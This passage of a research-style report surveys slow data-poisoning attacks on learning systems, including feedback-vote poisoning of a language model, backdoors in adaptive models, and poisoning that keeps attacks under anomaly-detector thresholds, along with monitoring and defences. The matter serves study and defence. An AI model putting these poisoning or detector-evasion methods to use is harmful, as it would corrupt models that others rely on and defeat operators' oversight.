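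Some attacks remained strong under realistic limits. Su and colleagues' attacker used the service's answers to train a substitute model. Against TENT, this worked as well as reading the real weights, with errors of 73.9 and 73.6 per cent. CoTTA was less robust on a larger image collection, where one existing attack, which submitted its samples in consecutive batches, raised the error from 62.5 to 72.4 per cent. Across the tests, consecutive batches generally did slightly more harm than evenly spaced ones.

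More recent studies set similar limits on what the attacker knows. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) tested models that adapt on separate devices and share their updates. Attackers with full access to the current model did more damage than those with only a substitute model, but the paper describes full access as unrealistic and treats it as an upper bound.

*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) studied an attacker who knows the model's original weights but not its current weights, its adaptation method or other users' inputs. The attacker tried to plant a backdoor, which worked around 90 per cent of the time while the overall mix of answers stayed close to normal.

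The backdoor works when the attacker's inputs and the victim's are in the same batch, so it doesn't depend on slow accumulation. Nguyen and Nguyen chose a trigger because they consider attacks on a whole class too conspicuous in this setting. Pushing some samples toward the target class also moves similar honest samples toward it, and the owner can notice the excess predictions of that class without any correct labels.

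## Where slow attacks have worked and where they have failed

Researchers have tested slow attacks on systems that monitor computer networks and industrial plants since at least 2008.

### Traffic monitors and network coordinates

Rubinstein and colleagues, who introduced the name "boiling frog", studied monitors that measure the volume of traffic on every link of an Internet backbone. The monitors used principal component analysis to find the few patterns that account for most of the normal variation across links, and raised an alarm when traffic didn't fit them. The operator regularly recalculated the patterns from recent traffic.

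An attacker who plans to flood a target with traffic can first send useless traffic along the same route, in varying amounts. The analysis then counts this variation as normal, so the later flood stands out less. In the fast version, the attacker sends all the useless traffic within a single training period. In the slow version, the attacker starts with very little and adds somewhat more each week, so each retrained monitor accepts more variation than the last. The slow version needed considerably less useless traffic but took several weeks. In 2009, the same group proposed a form of the analysis that gives extreme measurements less influence, which greatly reduced the effect of the poisoning.

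Chan-Tin and colleagues attacked network coordinate systems, which give each computer a position in an imaginary space so that the distance between two computers predicts how long a message between them will take. Each computer keeps adjusting its position according to what others report. Earlier researchers had added filters that discard reports too different from recent ones. The attackers therefore sent false reports with errors small enough for the filter to accept, then increased the error slightly each time. The honest computers' positions drifted, and so did the range of reports that the filter accepted. This did more damage than earlier attacks that used large errors.

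This attack is related to gradual label flipping but is not an example of it, because network coordinates are not classes. The attack on traffic monitors is more similar, because it makes hostile traffic pass as normal.

### A water plant that resisted

In 2020, Kravchik and Shabtai tested whether slow poisoning also works on neural networks that protect industrial plants. Their paper, *Can't Boil This Frog*, used recordings from a scaled-down water treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The recordings cover seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks. In a typical attack, a sensor reports a low water level in a full tank, so the plant keeps filling the tank until it overflows.

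The detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress short series of normal readings and reconstruct them. Kravchik and Shabtai scaled the readings so that each sensor's normal range had a width of 1, and the detector raised an alarm when a reading differed from its reconstruction by more than 0.2.

The attacker controlled one sensor and knew every detail of the detector and when the operator would retrain it. Retraining used only readings that had not raised an alarm, so the attacker needed a series of steps that each avoided raising one, as with the face templates.

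None of the ten recorded attacks the researchers selected got past the detector at full strength, even after poisoning. When the researchers weakened the attacks, four got through, but one was already below the alarm threshold without poisoning, so poisoning hid only three. The detector caught those three again after the researchers added two related sensors to it. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 exposed the fourth.

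Kravchik and Shabtai concluded that such detectors are harder to poison than systems that recognise images or malware. They suggested two reasons. Physical readings constrain one another, as when water flowing into a tank raises its level. The network was also small, so any change that made it accept a false reading tended to make it reconstruct real ones badly and raise false alarms.

### Successful attacks on the same kind of detector

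A year later, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) reported a different result with data from the same plant. The researchers tested seven attacks on water-level sensors and hid each in at least one configuration.

The simpler of two methods for choosing the false readings moved them straight toward the planned values and took a smaller step whenever the detector raised an alarm. It succeeded in 25 of 28 combinations of attack and window length, the number of consecutive readings the detector examines together. The other method calculated how each change would affect the retrained detector, and succeeded in 20 of the 28.

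The table shows how many poison samples the simpler method needed. Each sample is a long series of false readings, and the researchers retrained the detector after every sample.

| Attack on the reported water level | Alarm threshold | Samples needed, window of 2 | Samples needed, window of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four sudden changes | 0.2 | 1–2 | 5–32 |
| Another sudden change | 0.1 | 11 | 39 |
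| Slow rise | 0.1 | 1 | 8 |
| Slow fall | 0.1 | 3 | Failed |

In 12 of the 45 successful combinations, a single poison sample and one retraining were enough, so these attacks were not gradual. The results for detectors with longer windows are better evidence for slow poisoning, because the attacker usually needed many retrainings.

### Why the two results differ

The 2021 paper doesn't discuss the earlier result, but the two experiments are similar enough to compare. Both used the same two attack methods, so the methods did not cause the difference in results.

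The number of sensors doesn't explain why some attacks worked and others failed, either. In 2020, a detector that combined one tank's water level with its inflow, a valve and a pump resisted all poisoning, even when the researchers weakened the attacks. In 2021, detectors with the same four signals, the same alarm threshold and a window of two accepted large false readings after one or two poison samples.

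One difference between the experiments is where the attack data came from. The 2020 experiment used readings recorded during real attacks on the plant. The plant had reacted to the false readings, so its other sensors may also have shown unusual values. In 2021, the researchers altered one water level in recordings of normal operation and left the other signals unchanged. This may have made the false level easier for the detector to accept.

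The researchers made this change because the recordings don't include the true water level during an attack, and they couldn't reconstruct it precisely enough. The missing data also handicapped the attacker in the 2020 experiment, where the researchers had to work backwards from the attack to find a starting point for the poisoning. Some of the 2020 failures may therefore be due to this handicap and not to a strong detector.

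The 2021 attacks were also milder. No false reading differed from the true one by more than the width of the sensor's normal range. The researchers left out three of the ten earlier attacks, including two in which a flow reading fell outside the range by more than 20 times its width. The 2021 detector would have caught some of the original attacks however much it was poisoned. It scaled normal readings to between −0.5 and 0.5, and its reconstructions could not go above 1. One of the recorded attacks would have reached about 1.3 on this scale, which exceeds the highest possible reconstruction by more than the alarm threshold of 0.2.

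Tests on artificial signals also became easier for the attacker. The signals ranged from −1 to 1 in 2020 and from −0.5 to 0.5 in 2021, but the detector's threshold stayed at 0.2, so it allowed errors twice as large relative to the signal.

Neither paper varied these conditions one at a time, so we can't tell how much each mattered. The 2021 results refute the general claim that such detectors resist poisoning, but they don't show that an attacker could have hidden the recorded attacks at full size.

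Kravchik and colleagues also found that most of their detectors were more tolerant than necessary. The threshold could be as low as 0.05 without causing a false alarm anywhere in the plant's data. As they lowered the threshold against one attack, the poisoning needed more and more samples and eventually failed. Longer windows also made poisoning harder, and a score that penalizes both missed attacks and false alarms fell only from 0.85 to about 0.83.

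Running two detectors side by side also helped, at least on artificial signals. One had a window of 2 and the other a window of 22, and an alarm from either was enough. One attack needed eight samples against the first detector alone, five against the second alone, and 62 against both together.

With unlimited time, the attacker could make the detector accept any artificial attack within the range of the detector's reconstructions, but this often took several times as many poison samples as the original training set contained. Kravchik and colleagues consider unlimited attacks impractical because ordinary changes in the plant would undo the poisoning and a human operator would have more time to notice it.

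### When the plant reacts to the poison

Another weakness of recordings as test data is that a recorded plant can't respond to false readings. In a real plant, controllers open valves and adjust pumps according to sensor readings, so poisoned readings disturb the process. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) tested this on a widely used simulation of a chemical plant.

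The attacker falsified one sensor's readings to force a safety shutdown elsewhere in the plant. The shutdown was meant to come after the false readings had stopped, which would make its cause harder to trace. The researchers ran four such attacks, each with and without first poisoning the detector.

| Attack | Poison samples | Alerts without poisoning | Alerts with poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 276 | 0 |
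| 2 | 5 | 349 | 71 |
| 3 | 4 | 73 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 133 | 0 |

The remaining 71 alerts came immediately before the shutdown, too late to be a useful warning. In tests of the third attack, all four poison samples fit within 63 hours of simulated operation. A gradual attack on a detector that learns continually can therefore take less than three days.

The attack relied on extensive simulation, though. The same false readings sometimes caused a shutdown and sometimes didn't, depending on the state of the plant when they began, and the poison could also shut the plant down too early. The researchers used data from many simulated attacks to train one model to predict how the other sensors would respond and another to predict shutdowns. An attacker without an accurate simulation would have to experiment on the plant itself, where a failed attempt could reveal the attack.

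Kravchik and colleagues also tested whether poisoning works when the attacker doesn't know the detector exactly. Using artificial signals, they prepared poison on one autoencoder and tried it on another. When the two differed only in the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights, the poison still worked in 13 of 16 cases with one alternative algorithm and in nine of 16 with another. The paper's text gives lower success rates, apparently because it counts the 16 cases twice.

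Window length made more difference. Poison prepared for a short window usually worked on a detector with a longer one, but rarely the other way round. These tests added all the poison to the training data at once, without letting the detector reject any of it, so they probably overstate how often a real attack would succeed.

When the researchers replaced the autoencoder with a convolutional network, which looks for local patterns in the readings, the poison did not hide the attack in any of the 70 combinations of settings. It reduced the gap between readings and reconstructions by about as much as on the autoencoder, but not by enough to avoid an alarm. This suggests that keeping the type of network secret offers some protection, though a more patient attacker might overcome it.

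### Flipped labels in a store of old samples

In an August 2026 experiment, Ariffin, Haris and colleagues flipped labels, but not gradually. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* describes their detector, which learns new kinds of network attack in stages. It stores old samples and includes them in the training data at each later stage so that it doesn't forget earlier attacks. The test data had eight classes, one for normal traffic and seven for different attacks, and the detector learned two in each of four stages.

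The detector's final accuracy was 99.95 per cent when the store held correct labels. The researchers then simulated an attacker who could write to the store and who, after each stage, replaced every stored label with a randomly chosen wrong one. Final accuracy fell to 0.53 per cent.

The paper reports this result "at a 1% budget", meaning that the detector stored 1 per cent of the samples from each class. The attacker flipped the labels of all the stored samples, and the researchers tested no lower flip rate. Storing 5 or 10 per cent of the samples made almost no difference to the result.

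The two classes from the last stage make up 0.52 per cent of the test data. The detector probably still recognised these, since it had just learned them from correct labels, and got nearly everything else wrong. Ariffin and colleagues write that it assigned almost everything to a single class, but another of their measurements contradicts this. The poisoned detector scored 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives all eight classes equal weight, while a detector that assigned everything to one class would score about 0.001 at such low accuracy.

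A detector without any store also ended at 0.52 per cent, so by accuracy alone, a completely mislabelled store was about as bad as none. As in the *PACOL* experiments, correct samples of the older classes had stopped arriving, which left the store as the only source of labels for these classes.

The collapse might also be smaller in practice, because the test included normal traffic only in the first stage. Ariffin and colleagues consider this arrangement unrealistic and tested another with normal traffic in every stage, but they didn't repeat the label flips with it. Even a detector without a store had 77 per cent accuracy at the end of that test, so a mislabelled store would probably reduce overall accuracy less.

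This attack spans several updates, but it isn't a gradual label-flipping attack, because the random labels don't push one class toward another. It is also so conspicuous that it would soon be noticed. A stealthier attacker might relabel only some of the stored samples of one attack as normal traffic. The experiment doesn't show how many samples that would take, and its results come from one collection of traffic and one random seed.

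The researchers also used the store to plant a backdoor triggered by an unusual timing of network packets. Overall accuracy stayed above 97 per cent at every store size. They estimate that at least 95 per cent of the attack traffic carrying the trigger passed as normal, but three of their nine estimates exceed 100 per cent, so the exact figures are unreliable. Even so, an operator who monitored only accuracy would immediately notice the flipped labels but could easily miss the backdoor.

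### Votes on a language model's answers

Developers of language models can train them on users' votes, which act as labels because they mark answers as good or bad. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single user without special access can use such votes to change a model's behaviour for everyone.

The attack relies on a language model randomly giving different answers to the same prompt. The attacker can get the model to give a false answer some of the time and then use votes to favour it. Training on these votes makes the false answer more likely. Hillel and colleagues used this method to plant invented facts and false but plausible financial news, and to make a model write less secure code.

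Voting for a false answer closely resembles flipping a label, because the answer stays the same and only the judgement of it is wrong. Planting a single fact is too narrow to count as a systematic class error, but the shift toward insecure code comes closer because it pushes many answers in the same harmful direction.

Such an attack is gradual only if the developer retrains repeatedly on new votes and the attacker keeps voting between rounds. Repeated retraining might then help the attacker, because each round would make the false answer more common and so give the attacker more chances to vote for it.

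### Experiments and real incidents

All the poisoning attacks in this section were experiments by researchers. The results for industrial plants and the 2026 intrusion detector come from recordings, artificial signals and simulations. They show what an attacker could do under the stated conditions, but none is a confirmed case of a gradual label-flipping attack on a system in service. Kravchik and colleagues call a test on a real plant a natural next step, and note that their methods are too slow to calculate poison during a live attack.

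A real incident would also be hard to identify as a gradual attack. Suppose the company with the spam filter discovers that some customer accounts have been marking spam as legitimate. It would need dated copies of the training data and the model to show that the false labels entered the model over several retrainings and caused more spam to pass. If the filter keeps only four weeks of mail, the company may have discarded the earliest false labels by the time anyone investigates.

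| Case | What the system learned from | Size of each step | Length of the attack | Result | What stopped or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone traffic monitors | Traffic volumes | A little more extra traffic each week | Several weeks | Floods were more likely to pass as normal | An analysis that gives extreme values less influence |
| Network coordinates | Reports from other computers | Small enough for the filter to accept | Many successive reports | Positions drifted, with more damage than from large lies | Steps that were too small had no effect |
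| Water plant, recorded attacks | Readings that raised no alarm | Below the alarm threshold | Until no further step was possible | None of ten attacks hidden at full size | Large false readings; more sensors and a lower threshold stopped weakened attacks |
| Water plant, altered recordings | Readings that raised no alarm | Below the alarm threshold | 1–39 samples with the simpler method | All seven attacks hidden in some configuration | Lower thresholds and longer windows |
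| Simulated chemical plant | Readings that raised no alarm | Below the alarm threshold | 4–11 samples | Three attacks hidden, warning delayed in the fourth | The plant's reactions, which the attacker had to predict |
| Intrusion detector with a store | New traffic and stored samples | Every stored label | Three updates after the first flips | Accuracy fell from 99.95% to 0.53% | No defence tested, but the collapse was obvious |
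| Language model trained on votes | Users' votes | One vote at a time | Depends on the training schedule | False facts, false news and less secure code | Works only if the developer trains on the votes |

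## Telling an attack from ordinary change in the data

Suppose the company with the spam filter notices that customers are marking more messages as legitimate. The company can often use a statistical test to find out whether this is a real change or a chance fluctuation. If the change is real, finding out whether someone caused it on purpose usually takes information that isn't in the data.

### Three ways to watch for a slow change

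Suppose the company tracks one number every day, such as the share of incoming messages labelled legitimate. It measures how far the number is from its normal value in standard deviations, a unit based on the typical size of the daily fluctuations. An attack moves the number by 0.1 standard deviations a day. To keep the arithmetic simple, we first ignore the fluctuations.

A monitor that raises an alarm when a day differs from the day before by more than 0.5 never fires, but one that uses the same threshold to compare each day with a fixed starting point fires on day 6.

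A cumulative sum, a method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up the deviations over time. If *x* is today's distance from the starting point, the new sum is

new *S* = max(0, old *S* + *x* − *k*).

The allowance *k* keeps small deviations from adding up, and the sum never drops below zero. The monitor raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a limit *h*. With *k* = 0.25 and *h* = 4, this happens on day 11.

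| Day | Change since the day before | Distance from the start | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.1 | **0.6** | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 3.20 |
| 11 | 0.1 | 1.1 | **4.05** |

The fixed comparison looks best here only because the example has no noise. Suppose the daily fluctuations are independent and follow a bell curve. Even if nothing has changed, the day-to-day check raises a false alarm on about 36 per cent of days and the fixed comparison on about 31 per cent. The cumulative sum raises one about once in 77 days.

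The company would have to raise the fixed comparison's threshold to about 2.2 to reduce its false alarms to one in 77 days. If the number then rose by half a standard deviation and stayed there, the fixed comparison would take 24 days on average to detect the rise, and the cumulative sum would take 13. The day-to-day check could detect it only on the day it happened.

Honest drift can also cause alarms, when the data have changed but nobody is attacking. Ignoring noise again, suppose customers' habits permanently raise the number by 0.3. The fixed comparison does not fire, but the cumulative sum grows by 0.05 a day and fires on day 81. After a permanent rise of 0.6, the fixed comparison fires every day and the cumulative sum fires on day 12. The day-to-day check fires once if the rise is sudden and not at all if it takes a week.

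After an ordinary change in the data, the company will want to reset the starting point. But each reset also includes any shift an attacker has caused so far in the new starting point. If the company resets every five days, a number that moves by 0.1 a day never gets more than 0.5 from the latest starting point, so comparing it with that point never triggers an alarm.

Cumulative sums also depend on knowing what normal fluctuations look like. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) reports that, in tests on simulated robots, cumulative sums had a false-alarm rate above 95 per cent when there was no drift, because the monitored errors varied too irregularly. Cumulative sums can also miss attacks. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) reports that its poisoned robot data passed a screen of this type.

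### Choosing what to measure

A monitor can detect an attack only if it tracks something the attack changes. One that looks only at the wording of messages, for example, can't detect label flips. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) notes more generally that a change can invalidate the decision boundary while the distribution of the observed data stays the same.

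Flipping labels changes the share of messages labelled legitimate. In the running example, the spammer raises it from 50 per cent to 50.5 in the first week, then to 51, 51.5 and 52. With 10,000 messages a week, chance alone gives this share a standard deviation of half a percentage point. A weekly cumulative sum with the settings above would raise an alarm in the third week.

In practice, the share also varies with holidays, advertising and the spammers' own campaigns. If its standard deviation is 3 points instead of half a point, the same monitor doesn't fire until week 12, even if the spammer keeps flipping 200 labels a week. By then, the four-week training window will have been full of flips at the highest rate for five weeks.

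### When honest and hostile data look the same

Suppose the monitor has raised an alarm because customers now mark as legitimate the newsletters they used to report as spam. Either their tastes have changed or a spammer controls the accounts. If both cases produce the same messages in the same order with the same labels, no test on those data can distinguish them.

If an attack produces the same data as an honest change, no test can tell them apart, because a test calculates its result from the data. A test that detects 90 per cent of such attacks will also wrongly flag 90 per cent of the honest changes. Collecting more of the same data doesn't help. A company may have good reason to suspect an attack, for instance because spammers have targeted it before, but the test result shouldn't change how strongly it suspects one.

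The limit is less strict if honest and hostile data differ slightly. Statisticians measure this difference with the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probability of any event under honest data and its probability under hostile data. A test's detection rate can't exceed its false-alarm rate by more than this distance. If the distance is 0.1, a test that wrongly flags honest customers 5 per cent of the time can detect at most 15 per cent of attacks.

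Detecting an attack therefore depends largely on how closely the attacker imitates honest change. In *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, Barboza (2026) simulated changes in different parts of the process that generates the data and found that they produced distinct patterns. But knowing which part changed would not distinguish a customer who changes their mind from a spammer who flips labels, because both alter the step that assigns the label.

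### Evidence from outside the data

Verified labels can show whether the new labels are wrong. Suppose customers never make honest mistakes. In the first week of the attack, 50 of the 5,050 messages labelled legitimate are really spam. The company would have to check about 300 of them at random to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. By the fourth week, checking 77 would be enough. If customers do make honest mistakes, one wrong label is only weak evidence of an attack, and the company has to compare the error rate with its usual level.

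A wrong label doesn't prove bad intent, since an employee who has grown lenient would fail the same check. The attacker must also be unable to influence whoever checks the labels. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) considers systems in which correct labels arrive late. Poisoned labels can enter the retraining data before anyone discovers them, and the evidence of the damage is in the labels that the owner would normally treat as correct. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* describes a similar problem, in which the only validation data available during training may be poisoned too.

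The company can judge intent better if it knows the source of each sample. If 40 accounts opened in the same week supplied all 50 wrong labels, honest disagreement is an unlikely explanation. Source records are most useful when combined with verified labels. *BRFID* (2026) studied an intrusion detection system with three contributors, one of whom flipped labels. The combined model stayed accurate because it took a majority vote, but the hostile contributor's own model lost 15.63 percentage points of accuracy when that contributor flipped 60 per cent of its labels. The paper suggests that a server could expose such a contributor by testing everyone's model on a shared set of samples, once the contributor flips about 40 per cent of its labels. A slow attacker may stay far below that rate for a long time.

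The company can also check whether independent groups of users show the same change. If tastes have really changed, customers of other mail providers should also be marking the newsletters as legitimate. A shift in only one group is suspicious but doesn't prove an attack, because a real change may start among the buyers of one product. Agreement between groups is reassuring only if the same attacker couldn't have reached all of them.

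### Poisoned instances and poisoned concepts

By 2020, researchers had developed many drift detectors, mainly to signal when a classifier needed to adapt. One of the best known, DDM, monitors the classifier's error rate. EDDM measures the distance between successive errors, which makes it more sensitive to slow change. ADWIN compares older and newer data within an automatically resized window. The Page–Hinkley test accumulates differences in accuracy.

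After an alarm, a system that detects drift typically replaces the classifier with one trained only on recent data. This is sensible after ordinary change in the data, but during a gradual label-flipping attack, recent data contain the highest share of wrong labels, so retraining on them can speed up the attack.

Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, tried to build a detector that would follow honest drift but resist hostile drift. They distinguished two kinds of attack:

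- **Poisoned instances** are individual corrupted samples scattered through the data, for instance with flipped labels. They resemble noise. They don't usually trigger a drift alarm, but they can keep the classifier from adapting properly to a real change.
- **Poisoned concepts** are groups of samples that together form a consistent false pattern. Outlier filters have trouble with them because the samples resemble one another. They can trigger a false alarm and make the classifier adapt to the attacker's pattern.

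Early in a gradual label-flipping attack, the wrong labels can look like ordinary mistakes, such as a few pieces of spam marked as legitimate. But if the spammer keeps choosing the same type of spam, the wrong labels eventually form a pattern that a classifier can learn.

Korycki and Krawczyk's detector is a small neural network, a restricted Boltzmann machine, that learns to reconstruct samples together with their labels. It takes in data in batches of 25 to 100 samples and measures how far each reconstruction is from the original. It then fits a trend to the average error of recent batches. If the earlier trend no longer helps predict the later one, the detector signals drift.

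Two additions are meant to protect the detector's own training. One limits how much samples with unusual errors can change the network's weights. The other models noise explicitly and switches off input features that appear to be corrupted.

Korycki and Krawczyk tested their detector on 12 data streams of 1 to 9.6 million samples, six of them artificial. They either flipped 5 to 25 per cent of labels at random or inserted 10 to 100 false concepts of 250 samples each. They report that classifiers paired with five existing detectors often did little better than guessing as the share of flipped labels rose, while classifiers using their own detector did not decline sharply on any stream. Limiting the influence of unusual samples helped most against random flips, and the noise model helped most against false concepts.

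The paper's main robustness score is hard to interpret. The paper defines it as the relative loss of performance under attack, so lower should be better, but its tables present the highest values as the best. The accuracy curves are therefore a safer basis for ranking the detectors.

The experiment also has limited relevance to gradual flipping, because the flip rate did not rise over time and the wrong labels were chosen at random. Korycki and Krawczyk assumed that honest drift becomes more common as the stream progresses, whereas attacks may come and go and usually make up a small part of the data. An attacker who raises the flip rate every week fits their description of honest drift. They acknowledge that nobody can know in advance whether a change is honest or hostile.

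### Three experiments from 2026

More recent experiments have tested drift monitors under attack or gradual corruption, but none has tested them against a slowly rising rate of label flips from one class to another.

Hong's experiment comes closest to the slow pace of a gradual label-flipping attack. It used four simulated walking robots, each with a model that predicted its next sensor readings. After 300 normal steps, Hong began to distort the readings and checked whether the prediction errors raised an alarm in the remaining 700. Hong tested 16 strengths of drift and three types of monitor, with 80 runs for each combination of settings.

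When the distortion grew steadily, the monitor went from almost never detecting it to almost always detecting it within a narrow range of drift speeds. For one robot, the threshold lay between 0.0003 and 0.004 units per step, depending on the monitor's settings. The run may have been too short to detect slower drift. At 0.0003 units per step, the total distortion had reached only 0.21 when the run ended, and a monitor with a fixed starting point might have detected it later.

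No monitor detected a distortion that swung back and forth around zero. Hong concludes that prediction errors contain no sign of such drift, but the swinging distortion was also much smaller than the steady one. At a setting of 0.01, the steady distortion grew to 7 units by the end of a run, while the swinging one never exceeded 0.01.

Results also depended heavily on the system being monitored. For one robot, false-alarm rates were 12 to 44 per cent with almost no drift. Another robot was so unstable that, at one drift speed, it fell an average of 25 steps after the drift began, and no monitor raised an alarm.

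These results support using a fixed reference to detect slow change, but neither the robot nor its monitor learned from the corrupted data, as a model would in a poisoning attack. The distortion also affected inputs rather than labels. A model that keeps learning might come to predict the distorted readings, which would make the errors smaller and the drift harder to detect.

*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies drift detectors that themselves learned from poisoned data. A classifier sorted programs into malware and harmless software, and a drift detector picked the 500 most unusual new programs for a human to inspect. An attack succeeded only if the classifier classified a piece of malware as harmless and the drift detector didn't pick it.

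The attacker knew a tenth of the original training data and added correctly labelled harmless programs that contained a hidden trigger. The owner retrained both models once, from scratch. The researchers averaged the results over 30 runs on each of two malware collections. With the strongest trigger, the classifier alone misclassified at least 87 per cent of the malware that contained it.

Fooling both models was harder, and adding more poison sometimes lowered the attacker's success. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the drift detector's design. The detector is an autoencoder, which has to reconstruct each program accurately. As it trained on more poisoned programs, it spread them out more to tell them apart, which moved programs with the trigger further from the centre of the harmless class. In one configuration, their average distance from the centre rose from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number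 of poisoned programs increased from 100 to 1,000. The distance hardly changed in a larger autoencoder trained on the same data, so the effect doesn't occur in every autoencoder.

The study suggests that a second model with a different objective can catch what the classifier misses. It is weak evidence about gradual flipping, because the attack used correct labels and a trigger, and there was only one round of retraining.

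In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) flipped labels in a continuous stream. They trained five types of classifier on traffic from internet-of-things devices, such as cameras and sensors, and recorded the alarms from the drift detector EDDM. They flipped the labels of randomly chosen samples at a constant rate within each test. The table gives the number of alarms for classifiers with no added defence.

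| Classifier | No labels flipped | 40% flipped | All flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree | 13 | 13 | 10 |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 13 | 13 | 10 |
| Adaptive random forest | 13 | 3 | 10 |
| Leveraging bagging | 0 | 15 | 10 |
| Streaming random patches | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The number of alarms did not reliably indicate the number of flipped labels. Three classifiers produced 13 alarms on clean data, and one of these produced fewer when 40 per cent of the labels were wrong.

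Nwokoye and colleagues also report that no alarm coincided with a flipped label, even when they flipped every training label. With every label flipped, any alarm during training should have coincided with one, so there may be a problem with how they matched alarms to samples, and the result isn't strong evidence that the detector ignored the attack. The alarm counts are more informative, although they come from one data set without repeated runs. They show that an operator can't read an EDDM alarm as a sign of poisoning, but they don't show how EDDM would respond to a flip rate that rises slowly.

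### Warnings before overall accuracy falls

Overall accuracy reacts late because it ignores how close samples are to the boundary and because it combines the two classes. When flipped labels move the boundary into the spam region, the filter lets more spam through but blocks less legitimate mail, and the two effects partly cancel. The bell-curve example, with centres at −1 and +1, shows how large the difference can be between overall accuracy and accuracy on spam alone, both measured with correct labels and equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages.

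| Flip rate | Spam correctly recognised | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 10% | 81.3% | 84.0% |
| 30% | 70.6% | 81.7% |
| 40% | 57.7% | 77.1% |

The middle column shows source-class recall, the share of source-class samples that the model classifies correctly. At a flip rate of 30 per cent, recall has fallen by 13.5 percentage points, while overall accuracy has fallen by only 2.4. If the ten classes in the experiment with circles and donuts were equally common, misclassifying an extra 12 per cent of the circles would have lowered overall accuracy by about 1.2 points.

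In a more extreme example from the internet-of-things study, the Hoeffding tree had an accuracy of 94.2 per cent and a precision of 88.8 per cent without any flipped labels. A classifier that assigned every sample to a class containing 94.2 per cent of them would get the same scores, so the tree probably never recognised the smaller class. Only the recall for that class would have made this obvious.

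Measuring source-class recall requires a trusted reference set, and small changes are hard to spot. At the spammer's flip rate of 2.5 per cent, the filter would change its answer on only about three of 500 verified spam messages. Recall can also stay perfect until the model suddenly fails, as with the linear model, so the company should record the filter's scores for the verified spam as well.

The company can get an earlier warning by watching the labels before the filter learns from them. It would count how many incoming messages that closely resemble verified spam are labelled "legitimate". Suppose customers normally mislabel 1 per cent of spam, which is 50 messages a week, give or take about seven. The spammer's first 50 flips would double that week's count but raise the share of all messages labelled legitimate by only half a percentage point.

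Evidence for this signal is mostly indirect. In the circles experiment, the damage followed the flip rate within the source class, not the attackers' share of the data. Shah and Ghosh (2026), in *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs*, offer a theoretical reason to look at source-like samples instead of the target class as a whole. They studied models that generate images of a requested class and were trained on some mislabeled images. Let *β* be the share of the target class's training data that really belongs to the source class. When *β* is small, the target class becomes more similar to the source class in proportion to *β*, but its deviation from the true target class grows only in proportion to *β*². Doubling *β* therefore doubles the damage and quadruples the visible deviation, but that deviation is very small to begin with.

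Shah and Ghosh's measurements don't closely fit the roughly quadratic growth they describe. On handwritten characters, the deviation was 0.38 without an attack, 39.87 when *β* was 0.091, and 30.88 when *β* was 0.231. Even the smallest attack in this test was clearly visible in the target class. The models generated images rather than classifying them, so the theory applies to filters only by analogy.

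A third warning sign, which can be checked without labels, is that the current filter disagrees with an older one mostly in one direction. The company can run a frozen copy of the older filter alongside the current one and count the messages on which they disagree. In the bell-curve example, the boundary has moved by less than 0.03 after the fourth retraining, but this changes the answer on about 60 of 10,000 messages, all from "spam" to "legitimate". Ordinary variation between retrainings would tend to change some answers in each direction.

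None of the three 2026 experiments measured this kind of disagreement during a slow label-flipping attack. Hong's results are the closest support, since the monitors compared new errors with a baseline that the drift could not alter. The copy must predate the attack, but an owner rarely knows when the attack began, so keeping several copies of different ages is safer.

Ordinary drift also makes an old filter disagree with the current one, and it too can change answers in only one direction. To use its verified labels efficiently, the company can have staff check only the messages on which the filters disagree. If customers' tastes have changed, most of these messages should be ones that customers want. In the bell-curve example at a flip rate of 30 per cent, the filters disagree on about 1,100 of 10,000 messages, and 61 per cent of those are spam.

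## Limiting how far a slow attack can move a model

A company can limit the damage from an attack without recognising it first. It can restrict how much each contributor adds to the training data, which labels its filter learns from, and how much any one sample can change the filter. These restrictions also apply to honest customers, so the filter adapts more slowly when tastes really change.

### Caps on contributors

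Suppose the spammer controls 40 customer accounts, and the company learns from at most two labels per account each week. The spammer can then flip at most 80 labels a week, so the four-week training window never holds more than 320 flipped labels, a flip rate of 1.6 per cent. Continuing for a year doesn't raise that rate, because old flips leave the window as fast as new ones arrive.

A patient attacker could spend the year opening more accounts, so a cap works only if accounts are hard to get. The company might ignore labels from accounts less than six months old, or apply a single cap to all accounts that share a payment card. Both measures make each flip harder, but an attacker with enough money and time can still get past them.

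A limit on how many spam-like messages each account may mark as legitimate would protect the filter better than a limit on labels in general, because the damage from flipped labels depends on the attacker's share of the source class. How far an attacker can move a centroid detector is instead limited by their share of all incoming data.

With a cap, the filter learns less from customers who report a lot of mail, even though they may be the first to notice a new kind of spam.

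### Checking updates against trusted samples

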